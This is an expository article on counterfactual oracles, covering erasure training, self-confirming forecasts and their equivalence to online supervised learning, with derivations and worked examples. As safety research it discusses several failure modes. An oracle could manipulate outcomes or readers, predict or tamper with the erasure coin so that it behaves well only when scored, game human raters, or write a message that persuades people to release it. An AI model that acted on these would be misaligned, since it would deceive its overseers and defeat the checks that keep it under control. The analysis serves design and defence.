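# Counterfactual oracles as online supervised learning on randomly held-out episodes

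## Oracles, self-confirming predictions and erasure

In the AI safety literature, an oracle is an AI system whose only action is to answer questions. A counterfactual oracle is scored only on randomly chosen occasions when nobody reads its answer. On all other occasions, people read the answer and the system learns nothing from it. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Xavier O'Rorke published the design in November 2017 and revised it in June 2018. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts can score well by making forecasts that cause themselves to come true, and they meant the design to remove that incentive. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2019) argued in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* that training such an oracle amounts to online supervised learning, a familiar machine-learning procedure, with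 the training examples chosen at random.

Oracles attracted attention because they have few ways to do harm. An oracle affects the world only through its answers, and its designers can build it without long-term goals. Armstrong (2013), in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, judged such confined systems safer than AI systems that can act generally in the world, but still not particularly safe. An oracle's answers could manipulate people, and people may come to depend on the oracle.

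### Forecasts that change their own outcome

An answer affects the world as soon as somebody acts on it. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (Everitt et al., 2019) gives two examples from finance. If an oracle forecasts the price of a share one week ahead, traders who know the forecast will factor it into their trades, perhaps enough to make it wrong when it would have been right if nobody had heard it. A forecast can also cause the event it predicts. If a respected oracle forecasts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors and business partners may leave, and the company then fails because of the forecast.

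The bankruptcy forecast is a self-confirming prediction, which is one that comes true, or nearer to true, because people read it. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats two other common names, "self-fulfilling prophecy" and "fixed point", as equivalent. "Fixed point" refers to the fact that the forecast still matches the odds after people have reacted to it. The essay also warns that a system's attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if no forecast exactly confirms itself.

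A hypothetical example shows how strong the incentive can be. Suppose a company has a 10% chance of collapse if nobody reads a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds 0.85 percentage points to that chance as investors leave. The system's penalty is the squared difference between its forecast and the outcome, where collapse counts as 1 and survival as 0. A published forecast of 0% then has an average penalty of 0.10. A forecast of about 67% would be honest, because publishing it makes the true chance 67%, but its average penalty is 0.22 because the outcome is so uncertain. A forecast of 100% raises the true chance to 95% and has the lowest average penalty, 0.05. A system that only minimises its penalty would therefore publish the forecast that makes collapse almost certain, even without any aim of harming the company.

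### The erasure design

Armstrong and O'Rorke's remedy is to score an answer only if nobody has read it. An episode consists of one question and one answer. If the answer is to be scored, the episode also includes waiting for the outcome and scoring the answer against it.

1. People put a question to the oracle about something that a machine can check later, such as the price of a share in a week's time.
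2. The oracle produces its answer. Nobody sees it yet.
3. A random process, which the oracle can neither predict nor influence, determines whether erasure happens. The probability of erasure, p, is the scoring probability, and it can be small.
4. If erasure happens, the answer stays hidden from everyone and goes to an automatic scorer. The scorer waits for the outcome, compares the answer with it and issues the reward. The episode ends.
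5. If erasure does not happen, the oracle receives a reward of 0 and shuts down, which ends the episode. Only then do people read the answer.

Episodes with erasure are scored episodes, and those without it are read episodes. Armstrong's word "erasure" is slightly misleading, since the answer has to be kept until the machine has scored it. "Held out" can also mislead, because in machine learning it usually describes examples that researchers keep out of training so that they can test the finished model on them. Here it describes the scored episodes, which are held out from the reader and are the only ones on which the oracle trains.

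Everitt and colleagues analysed a version of this procedure with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows between variables stand for causal effects. They define a system as having an "intervention incentive" on a variable if control over that variable could raise its expected reward, which is possible only if a chain of arrows leads from the variable to the reward. For an ordinary question-answering system, arrows run from the answer to the state of the world and from there to the reward, so the system has an incentive to influence the world through its answer. In a read episode the reward is always 0, so no arrow reaches it and the incentive disappears. In a scored episode the incentive remains, but no arrow runs from the answer to the world, so the system, in their words, "lacks the ability" to influence it.

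The word "counterfactual" is easiest to understand in an episode where people will read the answer. The answer that maximises reward is still the one that would score best if no one read it. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar, Krakovna and colleagues, 2019) diagrams an idealised form of the oracle, in which the reward depends on a parallel, hypothetical world where no one reads the answer. Random erasure achieves the same effect without a machine that can evaluate hypothetical worlds, because the answer sometimes does go unread and the scorer can then measure what happened.

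A reader of Armstrong's post on the *oracle paper* objected that an oracle could answer every question with the same message K, which persuades whoever reads it to give the oracle the maximum reward. However often erasure happens, someone, say Alice, will eventually read K and do so. The reply was that the reward is episodic. Alice reads K only after the episode has ended, so nothing she does can add to that episode's reward, and a system that maximises the reward of the current episode gains nothing by persuading her. This reply is sound for such a system, but whether training reliably produces one is a separate and harder question.

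### The reward formula and the best answer

The reward for one episode is

R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here o is the oracle's answer, a number, and F is the outcome the oracle is asked about. S is a formula that computes a score from an outcome and an answer. E is the event of erasure, and I_E is its indicator, equal to 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by I_E therefore makes the score 0 in every episode where the answer is read.

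The formula S has to be a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is best when the forecaster reports its true expectation. Many reasonable-looking formulas fail this test. For example, if a forecaster puts the chance of a company's collapse at 10% and the penalty is the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, reporting 0% gives the lowest expected penalty, and people never learn that there was a risk. Similarly, a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one, which Everitt and colleagues use in their version, leads the forecaster to report the most likely answer without its probability, which is fine for some questions but useless for others.

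Squaring the distance solves the problem. With S = −(F − o)², the same forecaster faces an expected penalty of

0.9 · o² + 0.1 · (1 − o)²

which comes to 0.10 for a report of 0%, 0.13 for a report of 30%, and reaches its minimum of 0.09 at exactly 10%.

The general case takes two lines. Write 𝔼 for an expected value and a vertical bar for "given that". Read episodes contribute nothing to the expected reward, so

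𝔼(R) = −p · 𝔼((F − o)² | E)

  = −p · [Var(F | E) + (𝔼(F | E) − o)²]

Var(F | E) is the variance of the outcome in scored episodes. Nobody has read the answer in those episodes, so the choice of o changes neither the variance nor the average outcome 𝔼(F | E). It changes only the last squared term, which is 0 when o equals 𝔼(F | E) and positive otherwise. The best answer is therefore 𝔼(F | E), the expected outcome if nobody reads the answer. The scoring probability p multiplies the whole expression, so the best answer is the same whether p is one half or one in a million.

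In the company example, the oracle's best answer is now 10%. The forecast of certain collapse had the lowest loss, 0.05, when people read the scored answers, but its loss is 0.90 when they do not.

However, the design's answer predicts what would happen if nobody read it, and people will read it. In the invented example above, investors who see a forecast of 10% raise the true chance of collapse to 18.5%, so a forecast that would have been right if hidden becomes somewhat too low. A commenter made a related point under *an oracle standard trick*, an undated post in which Armstrong proposed a forerunner of the design. If people normally plan their business with an oracle's help, the commenter wrote, then a forecast that assumes the oracle's answer goes unread describes a world that has suddenly lost its best source of predictions, which is seldom the world they wanted to know about. The error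 should grow with the answer's influence on what people do. Unfortunately, self-confirming predictions also matter most when that influence is large.

### Online supervised learning

Supervised learning is the standard way to train a model on examples with known answers. A weather service, for instance, might give a model today's pressure and humidity as input and use its output as a forecast of tomorrow's rainfall. The rainfall the gauges record the next day is the label, the correct answer for that example. The loss measures how far the output is from the label, often as the squared difference between them. After each example or batch of examples, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers in the direction that would have reduced the loss.

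Developers usually collect and label data once, train the model on it and put the model into use. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out two well-known weaknesses of this routine in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. The world changes, so old examples become less relevant, and the training data may contain accidental patterns that do not hold in later cases. He suggested gathering labelled examples while the system is in use, which makes the learning "online", and making those examples as similar as possible to the cases the system handles. Labelling every case by hand would be too expensive for a frequent task, so developers might label a small fraction.

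In most textbook supervised learning, the model's output doesn't affect the label, just as a weather forecast doesn't affect whether it rains. But when investors read forecasts about whether a company will collapse, those forecasts can influence the outcome.

### Where the idea came from

Two lines of work lead to the equivalence. Christiano first considered how to supervise machines that trade assets, operate heavy machinery or fight wars. In *Human in counterfactual loop* he proposed that whenever such a system needs human feedback, it should flip a biased coin that calls for consulting a person with a small probability, 0.001% in his example. Whatever the result, the system predicts what the person would say if the coin had called for a consultation, and acts on that prediction. A system that made a million decisions would consult a person about ten times.

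His main reason was that people are slow and expensive, and an overseer who rules on very few cases can spend hours on each. The probability stays above zero because overseers who never intervene forget what they are supposed to do, and because the system needs some real judgements to learn from. The system cannot foresee the coin flip, so it must predict the human's verdict conditional on the human being consulted. This prediction has the same form as 𝔼(F | E), with a person's judgement in place of an event such as a bankruptcy.

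Christiano conceded that the scheme looked odd, but thought this was mostly because of how it was presented. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he defined it as "labelling a random subset of data and using it as online training data", where the data to label is chosen after the system has made its decision. The archived copies of both posts are undated, but the idea was public by 30 September 2016, when *AI Researcher Paul Christiano* (Kumar, 2016) described a project called "Counterfactual Human Oversight" with a recommended grant of $50,000. Christiano was then a doctoral student at Berkeley.

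Armstrong came to the problem from oracles. In *an oracle standard trick* he advised designers to pass an oracle's output through a random process so that the oracle acts as if nobody will read its message. Several commenters thought this meant deceiving the oracle, and one thought that separating an AI's beliefs from its actions was a bad idea on its face. Armstrong answered that the oracle would hold no false beliefs. Under the reward formula, an oracle can assign a high probability to people reading its answer and still do best by answering as if they won't, because it earns reward only when nobody reads the answer.

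By July 2016 the trick had become a design called the "Counterfactually Unread Agent", one of three proposals in a draft paper that Armstrong (2016) posted in *Three Oracle designs*. In the November 2017 paper it was called the counterfactual oracle, and it still had an explicit reward to maximise. Christiano then asked whether the reward was necessary, or whether a simple sequence predictor, a program that predicts the next item in a series, would do instead. In May 2019, Armstrong (2019) concluded in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that the predictor would do.

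Dai's post followed on 10 September 2019. He wrote it mainly for newcomers, because no prominent post explained the idea plainly and Christiano's used a different name for it. He did not accept that the design is safe without qualification, and listed several problems it leaves unsolved. His central claim is that the design, when built with machine learning, amounts to supervised learning that never stops, trains on randomly chosen episodes, and uses labels that the oracle does not causally influence. In his account, erasure means only that the current episode has been randomly selected for training.

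## Why erasure training is supervised learning

Dai's argument in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* requires four conditions: a supervised loss, labels that the answer cannot influence, learning that never stops, and random selection of the training episodes. If all four hold, maximising Armstrong's reward is equivalent to minimising an ordinary supervised loss.

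### The four conditions

The loss has to be a simple distance between the answer and a label, computed automatically without anyone reading the answer. If a panel of analysts instead reads the oracle's forecasts and rates them from 1 to 10, an answer can earn a high rating by impressing or deceiving the analysts. This is reward hacking, a familiar problem in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards for its actions. Dai preferred a supervised loss because it leaves no rater for an answer to manipulate. He later noted that he had changed his mind about this argument, which commenters on his post had challenged.

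The answer must also have no influence on the label. Designers of supervised systems seldom state this condition because it usually holds without effort. Dai would keep the answer in a protected system until the scorer needs it. People may still read the question and even use it to produce the label.

If the answer influences the label, self-confirming predictions return, and a proper scoring rule does not prevent them. The theory of such rules assumes that the forecaster cannot influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) cites a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicitly. Without it, strictly proper rules can reward experts for manipulating the world, as Chan showed in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022).

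Better scoring rules help only in part. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives rules for yes-or-no events under which the best report comes arbitrarily close to a fixed point, provided the forecast's influence on the outcome has a known limit. It also proves that no such rules exist for more than two outcomes. Even where they exist, they don't replace erasure. In the company example, such a rule would lead the oracle to publish the fixed point of about 67%, which makes collapse likely.

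The oracle has to keep learning for as long as people use it, so that it can adjust when the world changes. Dai warned, however, that an oracle built with current techniques might perform very badly while it is still adjusting, "possibly in a malign way".

Finally, a random process has to select the scored episodes. Suppose staff hide the forecast when they don't urgently need it, which happens mostly in calm weeks. The company's chance of collapse is 4% in a calm week and 16% in a turbulent one, the two kinds of week are equally common, and the question doesn't indicate which kind of week it is. The oracle will learn to answer about 4%, although the right answer is 10%. A coin flip avoids this error because it is independent of the state of the market. Random selection also supports Christiano's guarantee that good behaviour in scored episodes carries over to episodes where people read the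 forecast.

### From reward to loss

Let x be the question, together with any background data the oracle receives, and let θ stand for the model's adjustable numbers. The answer o is then a function of x and θ. The expected value of the reward I_E · S, from Armstrong and O'Rourke's *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), has one part for each result of the coin flip:

𝔼(I_E · S) = p · 𝔼(S | E) + (1 − p) · 0 = p · 𝔼(S | E)

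This equation holds for any event E, not only a fair coin flip. Independence matters because it makes p a constant. Independence from the question gives every question the same weight in training, and independence from the answer prevents the oracle from changing p.

An oracle that could change p would have a strong incentive to do so. The score −(F − o)² is never positive, so the 0 that the oracle receives in a read episode is the best reward it can get. An answer that could prevent erasure, for instance by confusing the machine that flips the coin, would get a higher reward than any honest forecast of an uncertain event.

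The best answer does not depend on p, as long as p is constant and above 0. At p = 0 the expected reward is 0 for every answer, so the reward does not favor a true answer over a false one.

Training changes θ in small steps along a gradient, which is the list of slopes showing how the expected reward responds to each number in θ. Since p does not depend on θ, it moves to the front:

∇_θ 𝔼(I_E · S) = p · ∇_θ 𝔼(S | E) = −p · ∇_θ 𝔼((F − o)² | E)

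The last expression contains the gradient of the mean squared error on the scored episodes. A supervised learner moves θ against that gradient to reduce its error, and a learner that climbs the reward moves θ in exactly the same direction. For a single scored episode, the gradient of the loss is

−2 · (F − o) · ∇_θ o

The gradient contains the error, F − o, and the effect of θ on the answer. It has no term for the effect of the answer on F, because nobody has read the answer, so the outcome would have been the same whatever the oracle had said. The training program can therefore treat the label, F, as a constant.

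The factor p reduces the average amount of learning per question, but a scored episode still produces a full-sized step. Armstrong and O'Rourke, for example, trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. They plotted its error against the number of erasures instead of questions, because the network learned only from erasures. The error fell to zero for profits in scored episodes but not in read episodes, where the published forecast had changed the result.

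### The extra term when people read the answer

Now suppose people read the answer before the outcome occurs and the scorer uses that outcome as the label. Write P(f | o) for the probability of outcome f after people have read answer o. A small change in the answer then changes the expected loss in two ways, and the slope with respect to o is

−2 · (𝔼(F | o) − o) + Σ_f (f − o)² · dP(f | o)/do

The part before the plus sign is the supervised gradient from the previous section of the derivation, with the label held fixed. The sum is the extra term, which measures how the expected loss changes because the answer makes some outcomes more likely and others less likely.

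In the company example, a published forecast o makes the chance of collapse 0.10 + 0.85 · o. The supervised part of the gradient is therefore 2 · (o − 0.10 − 0.85 · o), and the extra term is 0.85 · (1 − 2 · o). At the fixed point of 67%, the supervised part is zero but the extra term is about −0.28, so a higher forecast would reduce the expected loss. A learner that follows the full gradient from there ends at 100%. If it starts below about 46%, it ends at 0%, which understates the risk. A learner that follows only the supervised part ends at 67%. With erasure, the learner ends at 10%.

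Ordinary supervised software follows only the supervised part, because it computes gradients through the model and treats the recorded label as fixed, even when the forecast helped to cause it. A system that learns from rewards alone also picks up the extra term, because it learns to repeat answers that scored well, whatever the reason. A supervised loss therefore gives some protection against the pull towards 100%, but it still allows the forecast of 67%.

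Machine-learning researchers call forecasts that affect their own outcomes "performative", and many of them want to include the extra term in the gradient. *Optimal Classification under Performative Distribution Shift* (2024) presents an algorithm that calculates the "non performative" and "performative" parts of the gradient and adds them at every step. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021) reports that existing methods, such as repeated gradient descent, generally settle at a point that does not minimize the performative loss. It proposes estimating the performative gradient more accurately.

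That is an improvement if the aim is the lowest possible loss. But an oracle's lowest loss may require a company to go bankrupt, and a better estimate of the extra term would help the oracle cause the bankruptcy. Erasure makes every dP(f | o)/do zero in the episodes used for training, so the term vanishes for both supervised and reward-based learners.

### Zero reward or no update

In an online discussion of the design, Michaël Trazzi argued that the rewards of 0 in read episodes might mislead the oracle so badly that it never learns, because if p is small, nearly every entry in its history is a question, an answer and a reward of 0. Dai asked why the training program could not skip the update after a read episode, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem. Trazzi's impression from talking to Armstrong was that Armstrong thought the zeros were equivalent to skipping the update or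 would only slow learning.

For a supervised learner, Armstrong's view is correct. The program multiplies the loss by I_E, so in a read episode the loss is 0 for every value of θ, and so is the gradient. Skipping the episode has the same effect, except that many training programs carry over part of the previous step or shrink the model's parameters slightly at each step, and they keep doing this in read episodes unless the programmer turns it off. Setting the label, rather than the loss, to 0 would be a real mistake, because with p at 1% the oracle would learn to forecast a profit of 0.2 for a company that earns 20.

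A policy-gradient learner works from rewards and never receives the label. It assigns a probability to each possible answer, draws one at random, and adjusts θ in proportion to

(R − b) · ∇_θ log π(o | x)

where π(o | x) is the probability of giving answer o to question x. The baseline b is a reference level that the learner subtracts from the reward to reduce noise. Without a baseline, a reward of 0 produces no change, so the zeros are again equivalent to skipping.

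A baseline changes this. Suppose that p is 1% and that scored answers earn −60 or −140 equally often. The average reward is −100 in scored episodes but only −1 over all episodes. If the learner uses −1 as its baseline, every read episode gives R − b = 1, and the learner raises the probability of whatever it has just answered. These changes cancel out on average, because the learner draws each answer as often as its probability implies, so the zeros add noise but no bias. Scored episodes now give −59 and −139, whereas a learner that skips read episodes would use a baseline of −100 and get +40 and −40. If ∇_θ log π has the same size for all answers, the average squared step per question is about seven times as large with the zeros. In a long run of read episodes, the learner may also settle on an answer that it gave often by chance. Armstrong's expectation of slower learning still fits this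 case better than Trazzi's fear of no learning at all. Using one baseline for scored episodes and a baseline of 0 for read ones would remove the difference between including read episodes and skipping them.

Trazzi's worry is most serious for a learner that fits a reward model, which predicts the reward from the question and the answer, and then gives the answer with the highest predicted reward. Suppose the learner isn't told which episodes were erasures and fits the zeros from unscored episodes together with the real scores. With unlimited data on every answer, its predictions approach p · 𝔼(S | E), and the best answer is unchanged. With limited data, the zeros can make bad answers look perfect. At p = 1%, an answer that the oracle has given 50 times has about a 60% chance of never having been in a scored episode. Its record then consists entirely of zeros, the best possible reward under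 −(F − o)². The correct answer looks worse once it has received a score for even a small error. The oracle may therefore keep giving people the bad answer until that answer comes up in a scored episode.

This failure depends on an arbitrary feature of the scoring rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a family of proper scoring rules,

S_g(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o) · g′(o)

where g is any strictly convex differentiable function, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Choosing g(o) = o² gives 2 · o · F − o². This differs from −(F − o)² only by F², which the oracle cannot influence when its answer goes unread, so both rules have the same best answer. However, a correct forecast of a profit of 20 earns 400 under the new rule and 0 under the old one. A reward model that includes the zeros would now underrate answers that no scorer has checked, where before it overrated them. If the program skips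 read episodes, the zeros no longer distort the comparison under either rule.

Experiments on missing rewards partly support both sides. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2025), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, simulated a robot that waters plants on a 10 × 10 grid. The robot observed its reward only if it asked for monitoring, which carried a penalty of 0.2 per step. A learner that replaced missing rewards with 0 learned to always ask for monitoring, and one that ignored steps without a visible reward learned to ask whenever it watered a plant. Neither found the best policy, which was to water the plants without asking. A third learner found it by fitting a reward model only to the rewards it had observed and using the model's predictions everywhere else. These results are weak evidence against skipping updates in an oracle, because the robot decided when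 to be monitored, but they show why it matters that the oracle has no control over the coin.

In offline reinforcement learning, a system learns from a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) found in *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that assigning a reward of 0 to recordings without rewards often worked well, though it introduced some bias. Such recordings still show what happens after an action, which is useful for tasks with many steps. But an oracle's episode has only one answer, and the outcome of a read episode does not show what would have happened if nobody had read it. The oracle therefore has little to gain from keeping the zeros, so Dai's proposal to skip the update is safer. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's own experiment, the network already received no feedback from read episodes.

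### An agent's goal and a training procedure

The reward formula specifies a goal for an agent, while the supervised loss specifies how a program changes a model. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume an oracle of arbitrarily high intelligence that already maximises its reward. If it knows enough about the world, such an oracle can give the best answer to its first question, before any scored episode. A supervised learner starts untrained and improves only as labels arrive. Trazzi objected that the agent version therefore assumes somebody has already solved the hard problem, and that a version with learning is just training followed by use. Dai conceded that combining training before use with further learning during use was probably not original either. The part that did seem new to him was the rule that, if the system will learn from an episode, nobody sees the answer until that episode is over.

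Christiano saw no technical difference between the systems and thought the two descriptions differed mainly in language. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* he described the learner as "trying to do what the evaluator would rate highly", while most researchers would describe it as solving a problem with the help of some training data. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* similarly calls an agent's utility "a kind of fiction". A trained model receives no rewards, but people can often predict its behaviour by assuming it still pursues the reward it had in training.

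The choice of description does matter for read episodes. A reward of 0 means that nothing in the episode counts for the agent, whereas a skipped update means only that the training program does nothing. A missing reward can also be read in a third way. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) treats an unobserved reward as a real reward that the agent can't see. If a human supervisor leaves the room, the task stays the same, and the agent should carry on as if the supervisor were still giving rewards. An oracle that treated read episodes this way would again have an incentive to publish self-confirming predictions. Skipping the update doesn't by itself rule this out, because it doesn't determine which goal, if any, the trained model acquires.

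The descriptions can also differ in how much information the learner receives. Suppose an oracle forecasts a profit of 10 and gets a score of −9. The true profit could be 7 or 13, so the oracle cannot tell whether its forecast was too high or too low. If it receives the label 13, it can calculate the loss for every answer it might have given. The rule 2 · o · F − o² avoids this ambiguity because a forecast of 10 scores 160 only if the profit is 13. The right-or-wrong reward in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* provides much less information, since a reward of −1 rules out only one answer. A learner with only scores can still reach the best answer, but it will usually need more episodes. Dai's equivalence with supervised learning applies in full only if the training program receives the label.

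### A sequence predictor with an erasure symbol

In May 2019, Armstrong described a version without a reward. It uses a sequence predictor that receives a history h of past observations and its own past predictions. Each erasure adds the special symbol e to the history. To answer a new question, the system predicts what would come next if the history continued with e, even when people are about to read the answer.

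In the notation used above, the design requires that

P(F | h, e, o) = P(F | h, e, o′)

for every history h, every outcome F and every pair of possible answers o and o′. Once the history contains e, in other words, changing the answer doesn't change the probability of any outcome. This is the same independence that allows the supervised gradient to treat the label as a constant.

A supervised learner can implement this predictor by treating e as part of the input. If it trains only on scored episodes, every training example contains e, so the symbol carries no information and the programmer can leave it out. This is the learner Dai describes. If the system receives no explicit symbol but has a causal model of the world, Armstrong would have it choose the prediction that fits best assuming that erasure happens.

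The symbol e becomes useful if the predictor also learns from episodes in which people read its forecast, which it can recognise by the absence of e. Armstrong suggested comparing the predictions with and without e to measure how manipulative a forecast could be. In the company example, the prediction is 10% with e and the self-confirming prediction is about 67% without it, a gap of about 57 percentage points. However, the system has to learn what happens after people read its forecasts to produce the prediction without e, and erasure no longer protects that part of its training.

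## What random selection guarantees

A model can do well on every example its developers have checked and still fail in use, because those examples differ from the cases it handles later. Christiano argued in *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* that a coin flip after each answer removes this difference. The guarantee is exact, but it covers only what happens if nobody reads the answer.

### Drift and accidental patterns

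The world can change after developers train a model, so that the training data no longer represents it. Suppose they trained the company oracle when 10% of companies collapsed, and it learned to answer 10%. A recession then raises the chance of collapse to 30%. The average squared penalty of the old answer rises from 0.09 to 0.25, while the new best answer, 30%, would have a penalty of 0.21. A test on the old data would still give 0.09, so the developers wouldn't detect the problem from it.

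Training data can also contain accidental patterns, called spurious correlations. Suppose the developers took the records of failed companies from a liquidator's archive and those of surviving companies from a stock exchange, and the archive happened to round revenues to the nearest thousand. A model that uses only the rounding separates the two groups perfectly. It also passes a test on examples that the developers set aside, because those came from the same two sources. When the model is in use, every record comes from the exchange, so it gives every company a 0% chance of collapse.

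Christiano's remedy is to keep training on a random subset of live cases, which exposes both problems. In the recession, the scored episodes reveal the penalty of 0.25 and the 30% failure rate among companies. The model that relies on rounding receives the maximum penalty of 1 at the first scored collapse, and training pushes it away from relying on rounding.

He expected the full procedure to be overkill for most systems, since developers can usually fix such problems with less effort as they arise. He wanted to know whether any practical solution stays reliable in the extreme case of very powerful systems. If one does, he reasoned, people will probably find a workable method, even if it isn't this one.

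### The proof

Let z stand for everything already settled when the coin is about to fall: the question, the oracle's answer and the state of the world. As before, E is erasure and p is its probability. If the coin is independent of z, then P(E | z) = p for every z, and Bayes' rule gives

P(z | E) = P(E | z) · P(z) / P(E) = p · P(z) / p = P(z)

P(z | not E) = (1 − p) · P(z) / (1 − p) = P(z)

Random selection gives scored and read episodes the same distribution of questions and answers. If 3% of scored answers forecast a collapse with more than 50% confidence, the expected share among read answers is also 3%. The same is true of the answers' average length and of how often they contain a hidden message. The proof doesn't depend on how the oracle works or how capable it is. It also holds if the world changes over time, because it applies separately to each day's episodes.

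The result extends to the oracle's errors. Write F₀ for the unread outcome of an episode. Every episode has one, although people can observe it only if erasure happens. The coin has no more connection to F₀ than to the question, so

𝔼((F₀ − o)² | E) = 𝔼((F₀ − o)² | not E)

The scorer can measure the left side. Nobody can observe the right side directly, because in read episodes the answer has already reached its readers, but the equation shows that the two are equal. Training scores commonly look too good when a model has memorised its examples, but this measurement avoids that problem because the oracle answers before the training program has used that episode's label.

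These are equalities between probabilities, so a rare failure can by luck stay out of the scored episodes for a long time. They also depend entirely on the oracle being unable to predict the coin. Suppose a program generates the flips from the computer's clock, and the oracle can work out the result. It could then give careful forecasts in scored episodes and any answer at all in the others, and its record would still be perfect. Its answers would carry information about the coin, so P(E | z) would no longer equal p.

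Christiano claimed that there can't be any "noticeable difference" between the two kinds of episode, provided the learner cannot predict the randomisation. A cryptographic random-number generator would meet that condition, because no feasible computation can predict its output, though Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed one. Using one still seems an easy precaution for the arbitrarily intelligent oracle that Armstrong and O'Rorke had in mind.

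In his earlier post, *Human in counterfactual loop*, the coin flip comes before the system's prediction. The proof holds for either order as long as the result doesn't reach the oracle. Flipping the coin afterwards is safer because no result exists to leak while the oracle is working.

### Comparison with a fixed test set

A conventional test set relies on the same proof. Developers shuffle a pool of old examples and split it at random, so the training and test parts have the same distribution. The test then measures how well the model will do on further cases from that pool. It guarantees nothing about cases that arise later or come from elsewhere, which is why the model that relied on rounding could pass.

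Old examples appeal to an oracle's designers because the events happened before the oracle had answered anything, so it cannot have influenced the labels and nobody has to hide an answer. In the discussion under *Problems with counterfactual oracles*, Trazzi summarized the design as training in a sandbox (an isolated test environment), then using the model with its parameters fixed. A reply objected that this omits the crucial point, which is that random selection during use is meant to address the drift and spurious correlations that a fixed model suffers from.

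*Underspecification of Oracle AI* also points out that an oracle trained on historical data might learn to predict either what will actually happen, including the effects of its own forecast, or what would happen without the forecast. Both policies give the same answers on old data, so they have the same training loss. Their answers differ only when people start reading the forecasts. In the company example, the first policy would then publish about 67% and the second 10%.

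Live erasure can distinguish them because it hides forecasts that people would normally have read. The essay points out that this can produce a different model from training on historical data. In scored episodes, a forecast of 67% has an average penalty of 0.41, compared with 0.09 for a forecast of 10%. Scored and read questions also look alike, so the model has no cue for switching to 67% only when people will read the answer.

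### While the oracle is still adjusting

Christiano concludes that if the learner behaves well in scored episodes, it also behaves well in episodes whose answers people read. The same proof implies that bad behaviour is equally common in both. At a scoring probability of 1%, people read on average 99 bad answers for each one that reaches the scorer, and late labels delay the correction further. This supports Dai's warning, in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, about learners that are still adjusting to a shift.

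Trazzi had a similar worry about the period before the oracle has learned much. It gets feedback so rarely that it would spend most of its early episodes trying out answers, and it might by chance produce a message that persuades people to release it. Shutting the oracle down after it answers wouldn't help, because people would still read the message. People read the answer only when there is no reward to earn, which happens with probability 1 − p. One commenter reversed this in suggesting that such a message would do nothing if people read it only when the oracle receives a reward.

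Another commenter replied that nothing in training pushes the oracle towards such messages, and that the chance of producing one at random is infinitesimal. This argument is convincing for an untrained model that produces near-random text, but less so for a capable model given unfamiliar questions, because its mistakes are not random strings. Training the model before use, as Dai suggested, shortens the period of random answers but doesn't prevent later shifts.

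Christiano hoped that a good learner would need less adjustment because it would keep track of the order of events, allowing it to follow a trend or anticipate a change. Such an oracle might notice rising interest rates and raise its forecasts before the first company fails. He concluded that a human-level online learner was unlikely to "predictably behave badly" because of spurious correlations. The word "predictably" limits this claim to failures that people could foresee from the available information. A learner of similar ability should be able to foresee them too, but neither people nor the learner can prepare for a real surprise.

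### The unread outcome and the read outcome

The guarantee covers the oracle's error against F₀, the unread outcome. It doesn't cover the error against what happens once people have read the answer. Write F₁ for this read outcome. For a given question and answer, the average squared error in a read episode is

𝔼((F₁ − o)²) = Var(F₁) + (𝔼(F₁) − o)²

An oracle that has learned its task perfectly answers o = 𝔼(F₀). The last term is then the squared difference between the average outcome when someone reads the answer and when nobody does. Scored episodes contain no information about this difference, because nobody reads the answer in them.

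In the company example, where a published forecast of 10% leads to an 18.5% chance of collapse, the average squared error is about 0.158, compared with 0.09 if nobody reads the forecast. Only 0.007 of the total comes from the forecast being too low. Most of the increase comes from the outcome's higher variance, because a collapse with an 18.5% chance is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance.

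A commenter on *Problems with counterfactual oracles* warned that once people read the oracle's answers, the world differs from the one it trained in, so its predictions "can get arbitrarily wrong". The size of the error depends on how strongly the answers influence people and how many people read them. The reply was that these side effects will hopefully stay small if the oracle isn't looking for self-confirming predictions. Two simulations by Armstrong, one of them with O'Rorke, give some idea of how large the effects are.

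#### The 26 companies

The 26 fictional companies in Armstrong and O'Rorke's experiment had profits that ran from 25 down to 0 if nobody read a forecast. If people read a forecast o for a company with an unread profit of b, the company instead earned

0.7 · b + 0.6 · o

The network's error fell to zero only in scored episodes. The figures in the rest of this example, including the error that remained in read episodes, are calculated from the formula, not measured. A perfect forecast of unread profit is o = b. If that forecast is read, the company earns 0.7b + 0.6b = 1.3b, so the forecast is too low by 0.3b and the squared error is 0.09b². The average of b² over the 26 companies is 212.5, so the average squared error is about 19.1. A company with an unread profit of 6 gets a forecast of 6 and earns 7.8, while the largest gets a forecast of 25 and earns 32.5. More training would not reduce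 these errors, because the network is trained to predict unread profit and already does so perfectly.

A network trained on read outcomes would settle where the forecast equals the profit that follows it:

o = 0.7 · b + 0.6 · o, so o = 1.75 · b

For the company with an unread profit of 6, this network would forecast 10.5, and the company would then earn 10.5. The network's error would be zero for every company. Erasure therefore makes the published forecasts less accurate in this example. It also has no visible benefit here, because each company has only one self-confirming forecast, which does no harm. Erasure is more useful where a self-confirming forecast can bankrupt a company.

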